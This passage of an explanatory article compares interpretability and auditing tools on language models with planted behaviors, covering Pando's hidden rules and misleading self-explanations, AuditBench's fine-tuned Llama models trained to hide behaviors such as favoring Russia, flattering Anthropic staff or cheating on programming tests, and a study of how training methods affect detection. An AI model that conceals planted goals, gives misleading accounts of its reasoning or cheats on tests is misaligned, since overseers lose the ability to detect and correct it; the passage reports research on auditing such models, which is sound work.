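Plain gradients measure how strongly small changes to each part of the input would shift the model between yes and no, and relevance patching refines this method. When the model's explanation was absent or misleading, these two methods raised accuracy about 3 to 5 points above what the ten cases alone gave. They also helped when the explanation was faithful, but asking the model then worked better than any tool. Sparse autoencoders and circuit tracing, which maps how features influence one another on the way to the output, gave no reliable gain. The 90 percent confidence intervals are about two points in each direction, so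 small differences in the table mean little.

The misleading explanations lowered accuracy by only about two points, probably because the agent also had ten real answers that could contradict them. Without those answers, a reader would have had no evidence that the rule was false.

Because Zhong and colleagues knew the planted rule, they could also check whether the agent's rule named the right facts. For models without explanations, relevance patching raised the F1 score on this check from 61.6 to 78.4 percent. Prediction accuracy rose much less, because predicting an answer also requires the right cutoffs, such as a price of $40,000, and ten cases often do not reveal them.

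Knowing a model's rule in advance also helps explain why some tools failed. One of the AI models that judged cars answered yes only if the car was used. For a used BMW, the sparse autoencoder features included some labeled as references to the BMW brand and to specific car models. These labels accurately describe the prompt, but they don't identify the fact that decides the answer. Across the AI models that judged cars, scores from the two gradient methods distinguished facts in the rule from other facts well above chance for all ten facts, while scores from the sparse autoencoder were no better than guessing.

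Zhong and colleagues had an AI agent spend about 25 hours trying to improve the procedure for using the tools. The agent tested 78 versions, and the best one predicted only 1 to 2 points better than relevance patching. It found no useful new source of information inside the models.

### Hidden behaviors and an AI investigator

Researchers can also plant behaviors that would be worrying in a real model. For *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned versions of the language model Llama 3.3 70B to each have one of 14 hidden behaviors. For example, one version favors Russia's interests in policy discussions, and another gives only positive feedback to people who work at Anthropic.

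The researchers taught each of the 14 behaviors in two ways, either with sample conversations or with invented documents that describe the model as having the behavior. They then trained the models not to confess, either using only examples of good concealment or also using confessions as examples of what to avoid. Including the confessions generally produced models that were harder to investigate. This gave 14 × 2 × 2 = 56 models.

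The investigator was an AI agent based on Claude Haiku 4.5, a small Anthropic model. It could always chat with the model it was investigating, and in 12 of the 13 configurations it also had one extra tool. At the end of each investigation, it made ten guesses about the behavior planted in the model. Another language model checked the guesses against the planted behavior, and the investigation counted as a success if at least one matched. The researchers ran 16 investigations for each model and configuration. The table shows the overall success rate for some of the tools.

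| Extra tool | What it does | Success |
|---|---|---|
| None | Ordinary chat only | 35.5% |
| Text completion | Has the model continue raw text instead of chatting | 58.0% |
| User sampling | Has the model write the user's next message | 53.2% |
| Prefilling | Supplies the first words of the model's answer | 51.6% |
| Honesty steering | Shifts the model's activations in a direction associated with honesty | 22.3% |

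The three best tools did not use the model's internals. Their scores in the table are for versions in which a helper model wrote many varied prompts. When the investigator had to write its own prompts, the same tools were no better than ordinary chat. Sparse autoencoders helped little overall but sometimes helped a lot. On one model that was skeptical of AI regulation, they raised the investigator's success from 1 run in 16 to 8 in 16, though text completion and prefilling each succeeded in 15 in 16.

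Honesty steering did worse than no tool because it often made models confess to misconduct they had not been trained to commit, and the investigator followed these false leads. A confession is a very plausible explanation of suspicious behavior, and only the answer key showed that these confessions were false.

A success rate does not directly measure whether a tool's output is faithful. On a model that cheats on programming tests, the sparse autoencoder found features about the input and output formats of programming problems. The investigator asked generic questions about code and missed the cheating. A more capable investigator might have detected it from the same features.

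The scoring also doesn't penalize an investigator for nine false guesses if the tenth is right. It therefore resembles measuring recall without precision, the same practice that made overly broad neuron labels look good. But if the investigator finds a real flaw that Llama had before the fine-tuning, the guess counts as wrong, because the answer key lists only the planted behavior.

### Behaviors that are unusually easy to read

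The training method had a large effect on these results. Averaged over all tools, the investigator succeeded in 51.3 percent of runs on the easiest type of model, which had learned its behavior from invented documents, and 22.2 percent on the hardest. Text completion worked especially well on the easiest type, probably because a model trained on documents about its own behavior tends to produce similar text when given a document to continue. A tool that succeeds this way recovers training material that may not exist for a behavior that emerged naturally.

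*The Model Organism Lottery* (Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and colleagues, 2026) tested how much the training method matters when the planted behavior is the same. Each of the 61 models had one of three harmless quirks: false beliefs about baking cakes, a preference for Italian food, or a habit of mentioning submarines in military discussions. The researchers used seven training methods and adjusted them so that models with the same quirk displayed it about equally often. Otherwise, a tool might do better on one model only because that model's quirk was stronger.

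The researchers measured how often an AI investigator could name the quirk from an activation oracle's answers. The average was 41.1 percent for the directly trained models and 16.3 percent for 96 new models trained on conversations written by models that already had a quirk. The average was 10.8 percent for models that learned the quirk during a stage of their ordinary training instead of afterward, which is probably closer to how natural quirks arise.

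Mixing unrelated data into the training makes it more realistic but does not always make a planted behavior harder to find, although many researchers expect it to. In eight comparisons with the activation oracle, it made the behavior harder to find twice, made it easier twice and made little difference in the other four. The models were very small, with about a billion weights each. Szablewski and colleagues recommend testing a tool on models trained in many ways, because a result from one training method may not carry over to another.

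Karvonen and colleagues found no uplift on natural behaviors. They suggest that fine-tuned behaviors are easier to investigate because a fine-tuned quirk often appears in the activations as a concept that the prompt doesn't contain, such as the secret word of a model trained to hide it. An investigator can look for whatever seems out of place. The cause of a natural behavior is usually something in the prompt itself, like the misleading names "max" and "min", so nothing stands out.

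If planted behaviors are easier to read, a tool that fails on them seems unlikely to work on natural ones. Gupta and colleagues and Zhong and colleagues both make this argument, which is mostly reasonable. But planting can also put a tool at a disadvantage. The small gradients in InterpBench may have done this. The sparse autoencoders in Pando came from the original Gemma model and might have lacked features for a rule the model learned later. Zhong and colleagues partly addressed this by mixing general text into the fine-tuning of some models, to keep their activations closer to the original, but the autoencoders still gave no clear benefit.

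### Short rules reward short answers

Planted rules are also simple. A Pando rule uses at most four facts, a faulty model in the study by Adebayo and colleagues has one shortcut, and each hidden behavior in AuditBench can be described in one sentence. A tool that favors simple explanations will do well on such models even if it would fail on models with more complicated workings.

One hypothetical tool always names the two facts that seem most important. Another names more facts, one of which is always wrong. On a planted rule that uses two facts, both tools find the right ones. On a natural model that uses 12 facts, the second tool finds 10 of them.

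| F1 score | Planted rule, 2 facts | Natural model, 12 facts |
|---|---|---|
| Always names two facts | 1.00 | 0.29 |
| Names more facts, one of them wrong | 0.80 | 0.87 |

A benchmark of short rules would rank the first tool higher, although it misses most of what drives the natural model.

Pando's results show that a preference for simplicity can help about as much as some of the best information from inside the model when the rule is known to be a short tree. One of its baselines uses no such information. It generates 200,000 random trees with one to four facts, discards those that contradict the ten known answers, and predicts each new case by a vote among the rest. This added 2 to 3.5 points to the accuracy of the language-model agent that had only the ten cases, about as much as plain gradients did. With misleading explanations, it reached 78.5 percent accuracy, practically the same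 as relevance patching.

The GPT-5.1 agents also had instructions to favor simplicity, including "Use Occam's Razor". During the automated search, advice to start with one or two facts raised accuracy by another 0.6 points. Every tool in the main comparison used the same prompt, so these instructions do not explain why gradients beat sparse autoencoders. But they would probably help less, or even do harm, if the rules were long.

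Results were already much worse at the upper end of Pando's range. When the rules had four facts and the model gave no explanation, relevance patching reached 60.8 percent, while copying the model's answer to the most similar known case reached 59.0 percent. The rules that the agent wrote with relevance patching were short, and 81 percent of the facts they named were right, but they named only 46 percent of the facts that determined the model's answer.

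A planted rule with many exceptions would be a better test of whether a tool stops too early. Suppose a film-review program follows one main rule for 80 percent of reviews, and four exceptions each reverse the answer for another 5 percent. An explanation with only the main rule can match the program on 80 percent of reviews, and each exception it adds can raise this by 5 points, up to 100, so researchers would know the best possible accuracy for every length. At 80 percent accuracy, a one-clause explanation would be as faithful as its length allows. A three-clause explanation with that accuracy would have added detail without becoming more faithful, since the main rule and two exceptions could have reached 90 percent.

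The scoring would have to give the exceptions enough weight. On ordinary reviews, a tool that missed all four exceptions would still score 80 percent. If researchers instead tested equal numbers of reviews from the main rule and from each exception, the same tool would score 20 percent.

Researchers would also have to confirm that the model had learned every exception. Pando's filter required more than 95 percent accuracy overall, so a model that had never learned an exception covering 3 percent of cases could still pass. The researchers would then mark a faithful explanation wrong for leaving out an exception that the model does not follow.
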